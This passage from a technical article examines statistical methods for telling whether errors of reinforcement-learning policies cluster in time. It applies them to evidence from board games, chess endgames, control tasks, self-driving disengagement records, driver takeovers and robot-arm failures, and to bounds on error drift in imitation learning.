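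That second reading points to a weakness in the estimated correlation. Bursts raise it even if every episode follows the same rule, because they make steps in the same episode alike. Cutting the invented chain into episodes of 500 steps gives a value of about 0.035 only because some episodes happen to contain a cluster and others don't.

The reverse mistake is more common and more serious. Suppose half of a policy's episodes have an error rate of 1% and the other half have a rate of 20%, perhaps because half of the robots have a worn joint. Within each episode, every error is independent of the last. An evaluator who pools all the steps will find that the chance of an error is

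$$\frac{0.01^2+0.20^2}{0.01+0.20}\approx 19.1\%$$

after an error, and

$$\frac{0.99\times 0.01+0.80\times 0.20}{0.99+0.80}\approx 9.5\%$$

after a correct step. The stickiness ratio is 2.0, although no error affects the next.

The ratio is above 1 because errors occur mostly in bad episodes, which contain 95% of all the errors but only 45% of the correct steps. The step after an error is therefore very likely to be in a bad episode, so its chance of error is close to 20%. The other pooled statistics are just as misleading. For example, the variance-to-mean ratio in windows of 100 steps is 9.4.

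Collecting more data doesn't help, because the pooled ratio converges to 2.0. Comparing the autocorrelation at different lags can help, though. For this mixture, the pooled autocorrelation is 0.096 at lags 1, 10 and 100, because any two steps of the same episode are equally correlated, however far apart they are. When errors make later errors more likely, the correlation usually fades as the lag grows.

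The errors really are concentrated, so the mixture shouldn't be dismissed as an artefact, but it requires a different response. In a bad episode, ten correct steps in a row don't mean that the trouble has passed, and a supervisor who left after them would miss most of the errors that followed.

Hard phases also make independent errors look dependent. If every episode lasts 1,000 steps, with an error rate of 20% in the first half and 1% in the second, the pooled chance of an error is again 19.1% after an error and 9.5% after a correct step. Real data can contain both phases and dependence. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of language-model reasoning, found that errors were 2.87 times as likely after an error, but the error rate also rose with the number of steps, and this rise accounts for an unknown part of that figure.

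### Separating the causes by shuffling

A *permutation test* shows what values a statistic would take if the order of the labels didn't matter. The evaluator calculates the stickiness ratio, then shuffles the labels and recalculates it several thousand times. If 1% of the shuffled ratios are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is 0.01. The conclusion the test supports depends on which labels the evaluator allows to be swapped with each other.

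Shuffling *within each episode* randomizes the order of errors but keeps their number, so episodes with many errors can't by themselves make the real ratio stand out from the shuffled ones. Ritzwoller and Romano developed this version for basketball, where it keeps a good shooter's shots separate from a poor shooter's. They also proved that only a permutation test can have exactly the stated false-alarm rate when trials are independent and their success rate is unknown.

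Their test checks whether each sequence consists of independent trials with a constant chance of success. A hard phase changes the chance of success, so rejecting this hypothesis doesn't prove that one error leads to another. To account for hard phases, the evaluator can exchange labels across episodes at the same time step. For example, the label of step 40 in one episode may be swapped with the label of step 40 in another, but never with that of step 41. This keeps the error rate at every time step and breaks up the sequence within each episode, but it also spreads the errors of bad episodes across all episodes.

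A third kind of shuffle preserves both the number of errors in each episode and the number at each time step across episodes. Suppose episode 3 has an error at step 40 but not at step 90, and episode 8 has an error at step 90 but not at step 40. The evaluator moves episode 3's error to step 90 and episode 8's to step 40. Many thousands of random swaps like this remove any link between neighbouring steps but leave the bad episodes and hard phases in place.

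The table shows the results of these shuffles for three invented policies, each with 1,000-step episodes, an error rate of 10.5% and a pooled stickiness ratio of 2.0. The first is the mixture of good and bad episodes, and the second has the hard first half. The third is a two-state chain in which an error itself raises the chance of an error at the next step from 9.5% to 19.1%. Each entry is the average ratio after shuffling, assuming many episodes.

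| Source of the clustering | Real ratio | Shuffled within episodes | Exchanged at the same time step | Both totals kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad episodes | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Hard phase | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Step-to-step dependence | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If the ratio stays about the same after a shuffle, what that shuffle preserved is enough to explain it. Only the dependent chain's ratio falls under all three shuffles. With real data, the ratio often falls only partway. For example, if it starts at 5 and averages 3 after the swaps that keep both totals, episodes and phases explain much of the clustering but not all of it.

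The evaluator can also compare episodes at the same time step without shuffling. *ReCAPA* defines an *error propagation rate*, which is the rise in the chance of an error $k$ steps after an episode's first error, relative to a matched baseline without an error. If the baseline comes from the same time step in other episodes, the effect of a hard phase cancels out because it is equal in both groups. The effect of bad episodes remains, because an episode that has just had an error is more likely to be a bad one. In the mixture above, the rise after an error on the opening step is 9.6 percentage points at every later step. In the chain with clusters of 10, it starts at 90 points and falls by about a tenth with each step.

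Comparing errors by time step assumes that step 40 falls at a similar stage of the task in every episode. That holds for a robot repeating a fixed routine. But one board game may be nearly over at move 30 while another is still undecided, and a driving policy may reach a difficult junction at any time. For tasks like these, it makes more sense to align episodes by progress through the task, or to compare steps in which the system was in a similar state.

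No shuffle can rule out a hidden disturbance that occurs at random times. The frozen sensor described earlier would produce errors that look exactly like errors that lead to one another. The swaps remove both patterns, because neither the episode totals nor the time-step totals show when the sensor froze.

### Short episodes and small samples

Calculating the chance of an error after an error separately for each episode and then averaging the results avoids pooling, but it biases the estimate in the opposite direction. *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* (Miller and Sanjurjo, 2018) proves that such averages are too low for independent events.

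Their simplest example is three flips of a fair coin. For each sequence, they calculate the share of heads among the flips that come right after a head. Six of the eight possible sequences have such a flip, and their shares are 0, 0, 0, 1/2, 1 and 1, which average 5/12 rather than 1/2. The sequence with three heads has two flips after a head, but it gets the same weight in the average as a sequence with only one.

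The effect is large for rare errors. If a policy makes independent errors at a rate of 2% in episodes of 100 steps, the per-episode average is about 1.3%. In an episode with exactly two errors, given the position of one, the other is equally likely to fall on any of the remaining 99 steps, so the expected share is about 1% instead of 2%. An evaluator who compared 1.3% with the overall rate of 2% would conclude that one error makes another less likely, and could miss moderate clustering.

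The same bias affected a famous 1985 study of basketball, which concluded that players don't have streaks of good shooting and called the belief in a "hot hand" an illusion. Miller and Sanjurjo corrected the bias and found significant streaks in the same data. Shuffling within episodes accounts for the bias because the shuffled sequences have the same bias as the real one. When Ritzwoller and Romano applied shuffling to the basketball data, the evidence for streaks came almost entirely from one of the 26 players, who had made 16 shots in a row just after missing 15 out of 18.

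Testing many sequences raises the chance of a false positive. If ten policies are each tested at the 5% level and none has clustered errors, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear to. Ritzwoller and Romano first test all sequences jointly, then use stricter thresholds to decide which ones depart from independence. The outlier in their data passed the stricter thresholds, but the general claim about players rested on him alone.

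Their results also show how much data a test needs. For a test at the 5% level that should detect clustering 80% of the time, the number of steps is roughly

$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.64+0.84}{p_{11}-p_{01}}\right)^2$$

The worked example uses a 50% success rate, but for neighbouring steps the variance behind the formula is the same at any rate. If an error doubles the chance of another at the next step, detecting this takes about 750 steps for a policy with a 10% error rate and about 63,000 for one with a 1% error rate. Those 63,000 steps contain about 630 errors, and the test must distinguish between about 6 of them coming right after another error, as expected if errors are independent, and about 12. If only half of the episodes have the dependence, the test needs four times as many steps.

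Strong clustering can be detected much sooner, but rare errors still make the standard formulas unreliable. Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill test for dependence by using a chi-squared test to compare the four pair counts $n_{00}$, $n_{01}$, $n_{10}$ and $n_{11}$ with the counts expected under independence. By the rule of thumb they cite, no expected count should be below 1. In 10,000 steps of the chain with clusters of 10, 0.98 pairs of consecutive errors are expected under independence, so even this record is slightly too short for the formula. About 89 such pairs occur, an excess that any reasonable test would detect. In less extreme cases, the shuffles are safer because they don't rely on an approximation.

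### Finding where the clusters are

Once a test has shown that errors cluster, a supervisor will want to know where each cluster begins and ends. A *scan statistic* is the largest number of errors in any window of $w$ steps:

$$S_w=\max_t\sum_{j=t}^{t+w-1}E_j$$

The evaluator slides the window along the record, notes the highest count, and compares it with the highest counts in shuffled records. Comparing maxima is essential because the evaluator is searching many windows. If errors are independent and occur at a rate of 1%, the chance that a given window of 50 steps contains six or more errors is roughly 1 in 100,000, but the chance of finding such a window somewhere in 10,000 steps is roughly 1 in 100. An evaluator who spotted the window first and then calculated its probability would overstate the evidence a thousandfold. Trying several window lengths and reporting the best one also overstates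 the evidence, unless the evaluator repeats the whole search on every shuffled record.

A scan statistic is good at finding one intense burst. It is less useful when there are many small ones, none of which stands out, and it doesn't mark exactly where a burst ends.

The two-state chain treats every correct step as the end of a cluster, but a policy that has lost control may still pick the right action occasionally by luck. A *hidden Markov model* allows for this by separating whether a step is correct from the state the policy is in. That state is either calm or troubled, the evaluator can't observe which, and errors are possible in both. *Effect of payload size on goodput when message segmentations occur* (2019) models a wireless link this way, with a low error rate when the signal is good and a high one when it fades.

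Suppose the policy makes errors on 0.1% of calm steps and 70% of troubled ones. At each step, trouble starts with probability 0.001 if the policy is calm and ends with probability 0.1 if it is troubled. The evaluator sees two errors, a correct step and two more errors. If the trouble continued through the middle step, the probability of that stretch is $0.9\times 0.3\times 0.9\approx 0.24$. If the trouble ended before the middle step and began again right after it, the probability is $0.1\times 0.999\times 0.001\approx 0.0001$. The odds are more than 2,000 to 1 in favor of a single cluster. For an isolated error with long correct stretches on either side, the probability that the policy was in trouble is only 12% under the same model.

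Standard algorithms estimate the four chances from the data and calculate the probability of trouble at each step. They will return two states even if the data contain no clusters, so the evaluator should check that the model predicts new episodes better than a single constant error rate does. The pooling problem also affects this model. If the data mix good and bad episodes, the model will represent the bad ones as very long periods of trouble.

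A *self-exciting process*, or Hawkes process, drops the hidden state and lets each error raise the chance of later ones directly. In a version for separate time steps, the chance of an error at step $t$ is

$$\lambda_t=\mu+\sum_{s<t}E_s\,a\,r^{\,t-s-1}$$

where $\mu$ is the background chance, $a$ is the increase on the step just after an error, and $r$ is the fraction of the increase that remains after each further step. An error triggers $a/(1-r)$ others on average. With $\mu=0.001$, $a=0.09$ and $r=0.9$, that number is 0.9. The triggered errors trigger more in turn, so one background error leads to a total of $1/(1-0.9)=10$, and the overall error rate is 1%.

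These figures nearly match those of the invented two-state chain, but the errors are spaced differently. In the chain, ten errors occur on ten consecutive steps. In the self-exciting process, the chance of an error on the step after an isolated one is only about 9%, and the ten errors are spread over a much longer stretch with correct steps in between. A runs test would still detect the clustering, but less decisively, because 10,000 steps would contain about 130 runs on average, compared with 21 for the chain and 199 for independent errors. The variance-to-mean ratio in very long windows is about 70, compared with 19 for the chain.

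The fitted model also gives each error a probability of being a background error rather than a triggered one. A good fit doesn't justify treating these as root errors and cascade errors, because a self-exciting process can closely imitate the effect of a hidden condition that raises the error rate for a while. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (2010) shows a similar problem, in which traits shared by friends can look like influence between them. Telling the two explanations apart requires an intervention, such as correcting an error in a simulator and checking whether the later ones disappear.

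## What measurements of games and control tasks show

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether the errors of a deep reinforcement-learning policy cluster in time. Such a test needs a long record with every step labeled, and few researchers publish one. The closest evidence comes from board games, where a solver can judge each move, although researchers collected it to answer a different question. Studies of control tasks, cars and robots mostly record failures rather than errors.

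### Long runs of correct moves

Kong and colleagues checked each move their AlphaZero-style policies made in self-play, using 60 games and three separately trained networks per setting. In Connect Four, the plain policy chose a best move on 1,700 of 2,165 turns (78.5%). Its longest run of correct moves in a game averaged 17.0 moves.

Kong and colleagues did not compare that figure with the run that independent errors would produce, so the comparison here is a new calculation from their published totals. Suppose a policy gets each of $n$ moves right with probability $p$, independently of the others. About $n(1-p)$ runs of correct moves begin in a game, and each has a chance $p^k$ of lasting at least $k$ moves. The longest run is therefore close to the $k$ at which $n(1-p)p^k=1$, and a standard correction gives

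$$L\approx\frac{\ln[n(1-p)]+0.577}{\ln(1/p)}-\frac{1}{2}$$

The Connect Four games averaged 36.1 moves. With $p=0.785$, the expected longest run is 10.4 moves, well short of 17.0.

Kong and colleagues also studied Chomp, in which two players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular grid. Each choice removes that square and everything below it and to its right, and the player who has to take the top-left corner loses. Every move from a lost position loses, so they used the solver to grade only moves made from won positions and skipped the rest when measuring runs. The table also includes a second Connect Four policy, which received an extra training signal for favouring the solver's best moves.

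| Policy and game | Correct moves | Longest run if errors were independent | Longest run measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, Connect Four | 78.5% | 10.4 | 17.0 |
| Solver-trained, Connect Four | 84.9% | 13.4 | 17.0 |
| Plain, Chomp on a 9×10 board | 60.9% | 4.0 | 7.9 |
| Plain, Chomp on a 10×11 board | 47.4% | 3.2 | 7.6 |

In all four rows, correct moves come in longer runs than they would if errors were independent. For the plain Connect Four policy, the gap is about six standard errors if the 60 games are treated as independent. This overstates the evidence, because the games came from only three networks and games by the same network resemble one another.

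Unevenness alone doesn't show that one error causes the next, since the three networks may have differed in skill. In Connect Four, easy moves near the end could also account for much of the gap. In the printed game described earlier, the longest correct run was the last 17 moves, the final eight of which left little choice. Without those eight, the longest run is nine moves, compared with about 8.4 expected if errors were independent and occurred at the error rate in the remaining moves.

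The stickiness ratio for the shortened game is 2.1. The next move was an error after 3 of the 8 errors and after 4 of the 22 correct moves that were followed by another move. These counts are far too small to rule out a ratio of 1. Repeating the check on all 60 games would show whether any clustering remains once the forced moves are removed, which can't be determined from the published averages.

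### Errors at the start of the game

The plain Connect Four policy made an average of only 0.87 correct moves before its first error, compared with the 3.7 expected if errors were independent and occurred at the same overall rate. It often got the opening move wrong, even though the opening position had come up in every game it had played.

The solver-trained policy averaged 5.3 correct moves before its first error, close to the 5.6 expected if errors were independent. The extra training therefore removed the concentration of errors at the start, as well as lowering the error rate from 21.5% to 15.1%. In one printed game, this policy played its first 18 moves correctly and made three errors in the remaining 24, each of which changed the outcome under perfect play. A supervisor who had learned to watch the plain policy's openings would have needed to change which moves to watch after the retraining.

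In Chomp, the plain policy got the opening move wrong in all 60 games on both rectangular boards. According to Kong and colleagues, its play became consistently correct only late in the game, after much of the board was gone. In the printed 10×11 game, its first three moves were wrong, but the ten later moves that the solver judged were all correct. It made no errors in the printed games on square boards, which are much easier because the first player can win by taking the square diagonally next to the corner and then mirroring every move.

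One set of Chomp games offers weak evidence on whether errors follow errors. The first player starts in a won position on the 9×10 board, and the second player can reach a won position only if the first player errs. Every judged move by the second player therefore comes after at least one error. The solver-trained policy got 24 of 228 such moves wrong (10.5%), compared with 34 of the first player's 895 judged moves (3.8%). The plain policy always erred on the opening move, so the same comparison isn't possible for it.

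Errors were almost three times as common for the player who moved only after something had gone wrong. This doesn't prove that one error causes others. An error may lead to positions that the policy handles badly, or the games with errors may all come from a weaker network. The second possibility deserves some weight, because 34 of the 60 games contained no errors, while independent errors at the same rate would leave only about 22 such games. In the other 26, the first error came at nearly the same point, with a standard deviation of one move. Some of these games may be near copies of one another, in which case the 60 games contain much less information than their number suggests.

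A policy can also play ordinary games without error and still choose wrong moves in other positions. On the 10×11 board, the solver-trained policy made no mistakes in 60 games, but it got 6 of 35 positions wrong that Kong and colleagues had reached through random legal moves. The plain Connect Four policy chose a wrong move in 41% of 56 random positions, about twice its error rate in its own games. Part of that difference may come from the easy endings of full games. Even so, a test from the standard starting position mostly measures errors in positions the policy tends to reach.

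### A late rise in Go that comes from the scoring

Go appears to show the opposite pattern, with errors becoming more common late in the game. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) compares each move by human and AI players with the best move found by KataGo, a strong but fallible Go program, and records how many points the move gave up. Human players averaged an error rate of 5%, while the AI players' rate rose past 25–30% late in the game.

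Much of that rise is an artefact. These programs play to maximise their chance of winning rather than their margin, so a program that is far ahead can give up points at no risk. The study therefore cuts each game off at the first move where the chance of winning falls below 10% or rises above 90%.

An evaluator who skipped this step would send supervisors to the part of the game where their attention helps least. The published curves also average neighbouring moves, so they can show a trend over 200 moves but would blur a burst of errors lasting two or three.

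### Chess endings, position by position

Chess provides a much larger set of exact labels. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, on three- and four-piece endgames. They included every won or drawn position in which a wrong move could change the result, and counted a move as a mistake only if it changed the result.

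The ending with king and queen against king and rook has 1,579,833 positions. The table shows how many mistakes a network early in training and a strong network made. Each network played first without looking ahead and then with a search of 400 simulated continuations per move.

| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with search |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 141,104 | 3,750 |
| Strong | 4,011 | 46 |

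The strong network with search got about 1 position in 34,000 wrong. On three-piece endings, it made no mistakes at all.

The remaining mistakes were concentrated at certain *decision depths*. Haque and colleagues sorted positions by this measure, which for a won position is the number of moves to checkmate under best play, counting both players' moves. For a drawn position, it is the largest number of such moves to checkmate that could follow a losing move. With search, the program made no mistakes at shallow depths in this ending, but among deeper positions, mistakes did not reliably increase with depth. Without search, error rates were higher at depths with fewer positions, which may mean that rarely visited states cause errors.

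Without search, the strong network also made mistakes more often in drawn positions (about 2%) than in won ones (0.15%). Only 3.4% of the positions were draws, but at these rates they accounted for more than a quarter of the mistakes.

More search usually helped, but not always. In one position from another ending, the network's first choice without search was a winning pawn move. With searches of up to 1,600 simulations, the program switched to a move that only drew, and it settled on the winning move only after about 2,700. Adding a little computing time can therefore create an error.

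These results show that errors are concentrated in certain states. Haque and colleagues counted each position once, however often real games reach it, and their positions have no order in time. In a won ending, each good move brings checkmate closer, so a player would pass through the deep positions first, one after another, and errors might cluster at the start of the ending. Confirming this would require records of complete games.

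### Cart-pole, Mountain Car and Atari

For control tasks, the closest measurements are of whole episodes. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022) looked for failures of one cart-pole policy and one Mountain Car policy in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They called an episode faulty if the cart ran off the end of its track or the car crossed the left edge of its valley, but they did not count a falling pole as a fault.

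Their method, STARLA, is a genetic algorithm that splices together pairs of recorded episodes at points where the policy rates its actions similarly in both. It also alters single states slightly and lets the policy play on from there. A classifier trained on earlier episodes estimates which of the results are likely to be faulty, and the search favours those. The researchers then ran the candidates to confirm that the policy really failed.

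With a budget of 6,941 cart-pole episodes, the search found an average of 2,861 faulty episodes, while random testing found 2,291. With 4,448 Mountain Car episodes, the search found 657 and random testing found 591. These gains of 25% and 11% are much smaller than those Uesato and colleagues reported for the humanoid and the simulated car. One likely reason is that these policies failed often. A third of the random cart-pole episodes were faulty, which leaves little room for a search to improve on chance. Zolfagharian and colleagues note that the standard rewards did little to discourage these failures, and they expect real systems to have fewer.

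Where the failures happened is more informative. The researchers grouped states for which the policy's estimated action values were nearly the same, which reduced about 250,000 cart-pole states to 1,035 groups, and recorded which groups each episode visited. A classifier given only this record found 97% of the faulty cart-pole episodes (recall), and 97% of the episodes it flagged were faulty (precision). Adding the order of the visits improved accuracy only slightly.

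They also trained decision trees, which produce readable rules. One rule labels an episode faulty if it visits two groups of states and never visits a third. In the first two groups, the cart is close to the right-hand end of the track and the pole leans strongly to the right. In the third, the cart is on the right but still has room, and the pole is more upright.

The rule identifies a dangerous region, but the error probably happened before the cart got there. Catching a pole that leans to the right means pushing right, and by this point that push sends the cart off the track. Zolfagharian and colleagues write that the policy has no choice. Letting the pole fall would have avoided the fault as they define it, but would hardly be good control. A supervisor who began watching when the rule's conditions were met would be too late, and would do better to watch the cart as it approaches the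 region.

The rules had a median precision of about 99% for cart-pole and 96% for Mountain Car, but these figures probably overstate how well they predict failure. The faulty episodes came from the genetic search and the others from random runs, so a decision tree could score well partly by separating the two sources. Reaching a state right beside the end of the track is also nearly the same as failing. The rules are therefore better evidence that failures happen in the same places than that they can be predicted early.

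Atari studies generally publish scores, although the simulator can save every frame and so could provide far longer records. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) summarises each training run by its mean return per episode over the last tenth of training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tests each policy on 30 episodes per game and reports aggregate scores, which fell sharply when the researchers simplified the games. Neither score shows when the bad actions happened. The Beamrider figures from Grushin and colleagues do include times, but for lost ships rather than bad actions.

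### Self-driving cars and driver assistance

The best-dated failure records come from self-driving cars on public roads. California requires companies that test these cars to report every *disengagement*, meaning each time the system or the safety driver ends self-driving mode. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, studied 479 disengagements from four companies over two years ending in November 2019.

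Disengagement records can show whether problems on the road cluster in time, but a disengagement is not the same as an error or a crash. A nervous driver may take over from a car that was doing nothing wrong, and a dangerous action that nobody interrupts does not appear in the records. The records also don't separate a policy trained by reinforcement learning from the rest of the car's software.

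For some companies it did. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) models each company's monthly count from a steady trend and the number of miles driven, then compares the leftover variance with the expected count. The result is like the variance-to-mean ratio described earlier, except that the expected count can change from month to month.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Variance relative to expected count |
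|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | 2.03 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | 1.09 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | 2.99 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | 1.12 |

If disengagements were independent, the ratio would fall between about 0.5 and 1.7 in 95% of cases, given 24 monthly counts and two fitted numbers. Waymo's disengagements are clearly more uneven than expected by chance, and Pony AI's probably are too, although its counts are so small that the range is unreliable for it. Cruise's and Zoox's disengagements are consistent with independence.

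Waymo's rate fell by about 2% a month. That decline is 1.9 standard errors from zero if the events are independent, but only 1.3 after allowing for the extra variance, which is weak evidence of any improvement.

The extra variance could come from changes in the fleet or in the routes the cars drove, among other things. Defective individual cars seem a less likely cause. Hong and colleagues found little evidence that some vehicles had persistently higher disengagement rates than others from the same company. But Waymo cars averaged fewer than two disengagements each and Cruise cars about half of one, so their test had very little data. Every disengagement in the first 200 days of Pony AI's data came from just two cars.

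Other researchers can reuse these records, which are part of the collection described in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025). The records give the day of each event but not the time, and mileage only by month. That is enough detail to look for weeks with unusually many events, but not to detect a cluster of events within one drive.

Any such analysis also has to account for exposure. Zoox had about a quarter as many disengagements as Waymo but seven times the rate per mile. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) finds that most crashes of automated vehicles happened between 2 and 7 p.m. These are raw counts, so the peak may only reflect heavier traffic during those hours.

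Data at the scale of seconds comes from driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a person stays responsible. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers from 2,585 drives, an average of more than six per drive. Each recording covers the ten seconds before the system switched off and the ten seconds after.

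The danger doesn't end as soon as a person takes over. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. Wang and Zhou calculated the *time to collision*, which is how long the two vehicles would take to meet if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of these cases, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. The switch-off also doesn't reliably show when the driver noticed a problem. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had started to act before it.

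This collection has several takeovers per drive, but the way it was filtered limits its use for testing clustering. Wang and Zhou required a minimum time in each mode around every takeover and merged rapid repeats. This keeps out sensor glitches, but it also removes real bursts in which a driver hands back control and has to take it again almost immediately. The filtered data could still show whether takeovers cluster over minutes, if the analysis separated takeovers caused by problems from those made for planned turns and stops.

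### Robot arms

Robot studies tend to record how far a failed attempt got. *RoboHarness-RL* (2026) does this for simulated robot arms controlled by a vision-language model. The share of failed episodes that reached the placement stage rose from 77% before reinforcement learning to 88% after it. In these episodes, the robot picked up an object and put it down, but not as the task required.

Placement almost certainly didn't get worse, although that makes it look as if it did. Episodes in which the robot never closed its gripper, or never placed what it was holding, fell from 58 to 8, and those in which it closed the gripper on nothing went from 20 to 18. If these categories cover every failure, placement failures also fell, from roughly 260 to 190, but by a smaller proportion than the easier failures did. A supervisor should still watch placement most closely, since it accounts for most of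 the remaining failures.

From the 183 starting states where both versions failed, the version trained by reinforcement learning tried to pick up and place an object an average of 3.2 times per episode, compared with 2.4 for the earlier version. Several failed attempts in one episode could reflect several errors in a short time or one persistent error, such as a wrong target location for the object.

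*LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) describes a case of the second kind. A robot failed to grasp a black bowl, then moved its empty gripper along the planned path to the plate as if it were holding the bowl. Each movement toward the plate was a new error, so a single slip would appear in the record as an unbroken run of errors. The case shows how a cluster could form, but the study gives it only as an illustration and does not measure how long such runs last.

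When researchers time robot failures, they usually assign one moment to each failed attempt. Dong and colleagues mark the moment when the robot has first departed from every workable path. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) uses the earlier of two moments. The first is the last time the robot's hand lost its grip on the object it needed. The second is a deadline, the step by which nine in ten successful attempts had reached a stage that the failed attempt never reached. The deadline lets researchers time a failure in which the robot was only slow, but it may fall long after the action that caused the failure.

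Such timings are enough for testing a failure detector but, like tracing back from a failure, they can't reveal clusters within an attempt.

Better data is scarce partly because labeling it takes a lot of work. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) defines failure by whether the robot completed the task, which avoids writing separate criteria for every task and labeling each time step. Du and colleagues collected labels for each action, which are closer to what a clustering test needs, although their robots took instructions from a language model. Those labels cover both successful and failed episodes, so researchers could use them to calculate how often one failed action follows another.

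## Finding out why errors cluster

The records described so far can show that errors cluster but not why, and the right response depends on the cause. If one error leads to the next, a supervisor can prevent the rest by preventing the first. If the policy has entered a situation it handles badly, or a sensor has failed, correcting one action does little to prevent further errors, and a person may have to stay in control until the problem ends.

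### A policy without memory can't be upset by its mistakes

A person who notices a mistake may become anxious or reckless and make another, but a policy without memory can't react this way because its input contains no record of its past mistakes. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, studied AlphaZero networks for four board games. Each network received only the current positions of the pieces, so it gave the same output for a position whether a blunder or perfect play had led to it.

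Suppose a policy chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a\mid s)$. Its chance of an error in that state is

$$e(s)=\sum_{a:\,L(s,a)>\tau}\pi(a\mid s)$$

where $L(s,a)$ is the loss from the action and $\tau$ is the threshold for an error. Nothing in this formula refers to earlier steps. The chance of an error just after an error is therefore an average of $e(s)$ over the states that follow errors:

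$$P(E_{t+1}=1\mid E_t=1)=\sum_s P(s_{t+1}=s\mid E_t=1)\,e(s)$$

If this chance is unusually high, errors tend to be followed by error-prone states. Either the first error led to those states, or the policy was already in a series of them when it made that error.

The argument works only if the state includes everything that carries over from one step to the next, such as a frozen sensor reading or an action that the game is still repeating. Some policies also have a memory. A recurrent network passes internal values from each step to the next, and many Atari policies receive the last four frames, so traces of an error remain briefly in their input. An experimenter can test whether this memory matters by erasing it after an error and letting the policy continue.

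Human chess players, by contrast, made more mistakes after small inaccuracies and, to a lesser extent, after larger mistakes, but seemed to become more careful after their worst blunders. Adhikari, Anatolyev and Dagaev (2023) found this in *Do Mistakes Provoke New Mistakes?*, which analysed 64,404 moves from 885 games at a top tournament. They used the chess program Stockfish to score how much each move worsened the player's position, then tested whether a player's last five moves predicted the quality of the next.

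The finding about blunders is less clear than it looks because the statistical model also included the average size of a player's recent mistakes and the size of the worst one, both of which predicted worse play. A blunder raises both measures, so its separate calming effect may offset only part of the worse play they predict.

Adhikari and colleagues attribute the errors that follow inaccuracies to *tilt*, a poker term for bad decisions made in an emotional state, but acknowledge other explanations, such as players taking more risks in worse positions. Their model accounted for the players' ratings, which player had the better position, the number of pieces taken and the colour played, but not for how hard each position was. A complicated position can last several moves and cause a series of inaccuracies even if the player stays calm. Giving the same positions to a chess program with no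 memory of earlier moves would test this. If the program also erred more in the positions that followed human inaccuracies, the positions would explain at least part of the pattern.

### Drift after a first error

An error can take a policy into states it didn't learn to handle. There it makes more errors, which take it further from familiar states. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) describes this process in imitation learning, where a policy learns by copying an expert's actions.

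Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, bounded how much such drift can hurt performance. Suppose an episode has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. If a policy disagrees with the expert on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of steps, measured in the states the expert visits, its expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most $\varepsilon T^2$.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short informal derivation. If the chance of disagreement is $\varepsilon$ at every step until the first one, the first disagreement comes at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$. In the worst case, the policy never recovers and pays the full cost of 1 on each of the remaining $T-t+1$ steps. The expected extra cost is then at most

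$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1)\;\le\;\varepsilon\sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t+1)\;=\;\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\;\le\;\varepsilon T^2$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to make the first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that mistake can affect. The extra cost also can't exceed $T$, because each step has a cost of at most 1.

With a disagreement rate of 0.1% and 500 steps, the first sum gives an expected loss of 107 steps, while the bound is 250. Doubling the episode to 1,000 steps more than triples the expected loss, to 368 steps.

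The bound assumes a fixed episode length and a limited cost per step. It also measures the error rate only on the expert's states, so it has to allow for the worst possible behavior once the policy leaves them. Rajaraman and colleagues constructed tasks that reach this worst case, where no learning method can avoid quadratic growth, even if the learner can consult the expert during training, because it knows nothing about the states it has never visited. But they also point out that in Ross and Bagnell's example, a policy that copied a single expert demonstration would lose nothing.

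Recovery changes the result. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, measured the disagreement rate in the states that the policy itself visits. They let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most

$$uT\varepsilon_\pi$$

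where $\varepsilon_\pi$ is the new disagreement rate. If the expert can undo any mistake within a few steps, $u$ is small and the bound grows only in proportion to the length of the episode. With $u=10$ and the same rate of 0.1%, the loss over 500 steps is at most 5. If one mistake can ruin the whole episode, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the quadratic growth returns.

Losses can be high even in a task where an expert could easily recover from mistakes, because the policy may not have learned to recover. It would then make bursts of errors after a first mistake, which would raise $\varepsilon_\pi$ even if its error rate in the expert's states was tiny.

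Policies trained by reinforcement learning differ from those in the theorem because they are trained in states that their own actions lead to, including states that follow some of their mistakes. They can still drift if training rarely reached the states that follow a particular error. A large loss isn't evidence of drift, though. The wrong push in the earlier cart-pole example caused a large loss, but no further errors followed.

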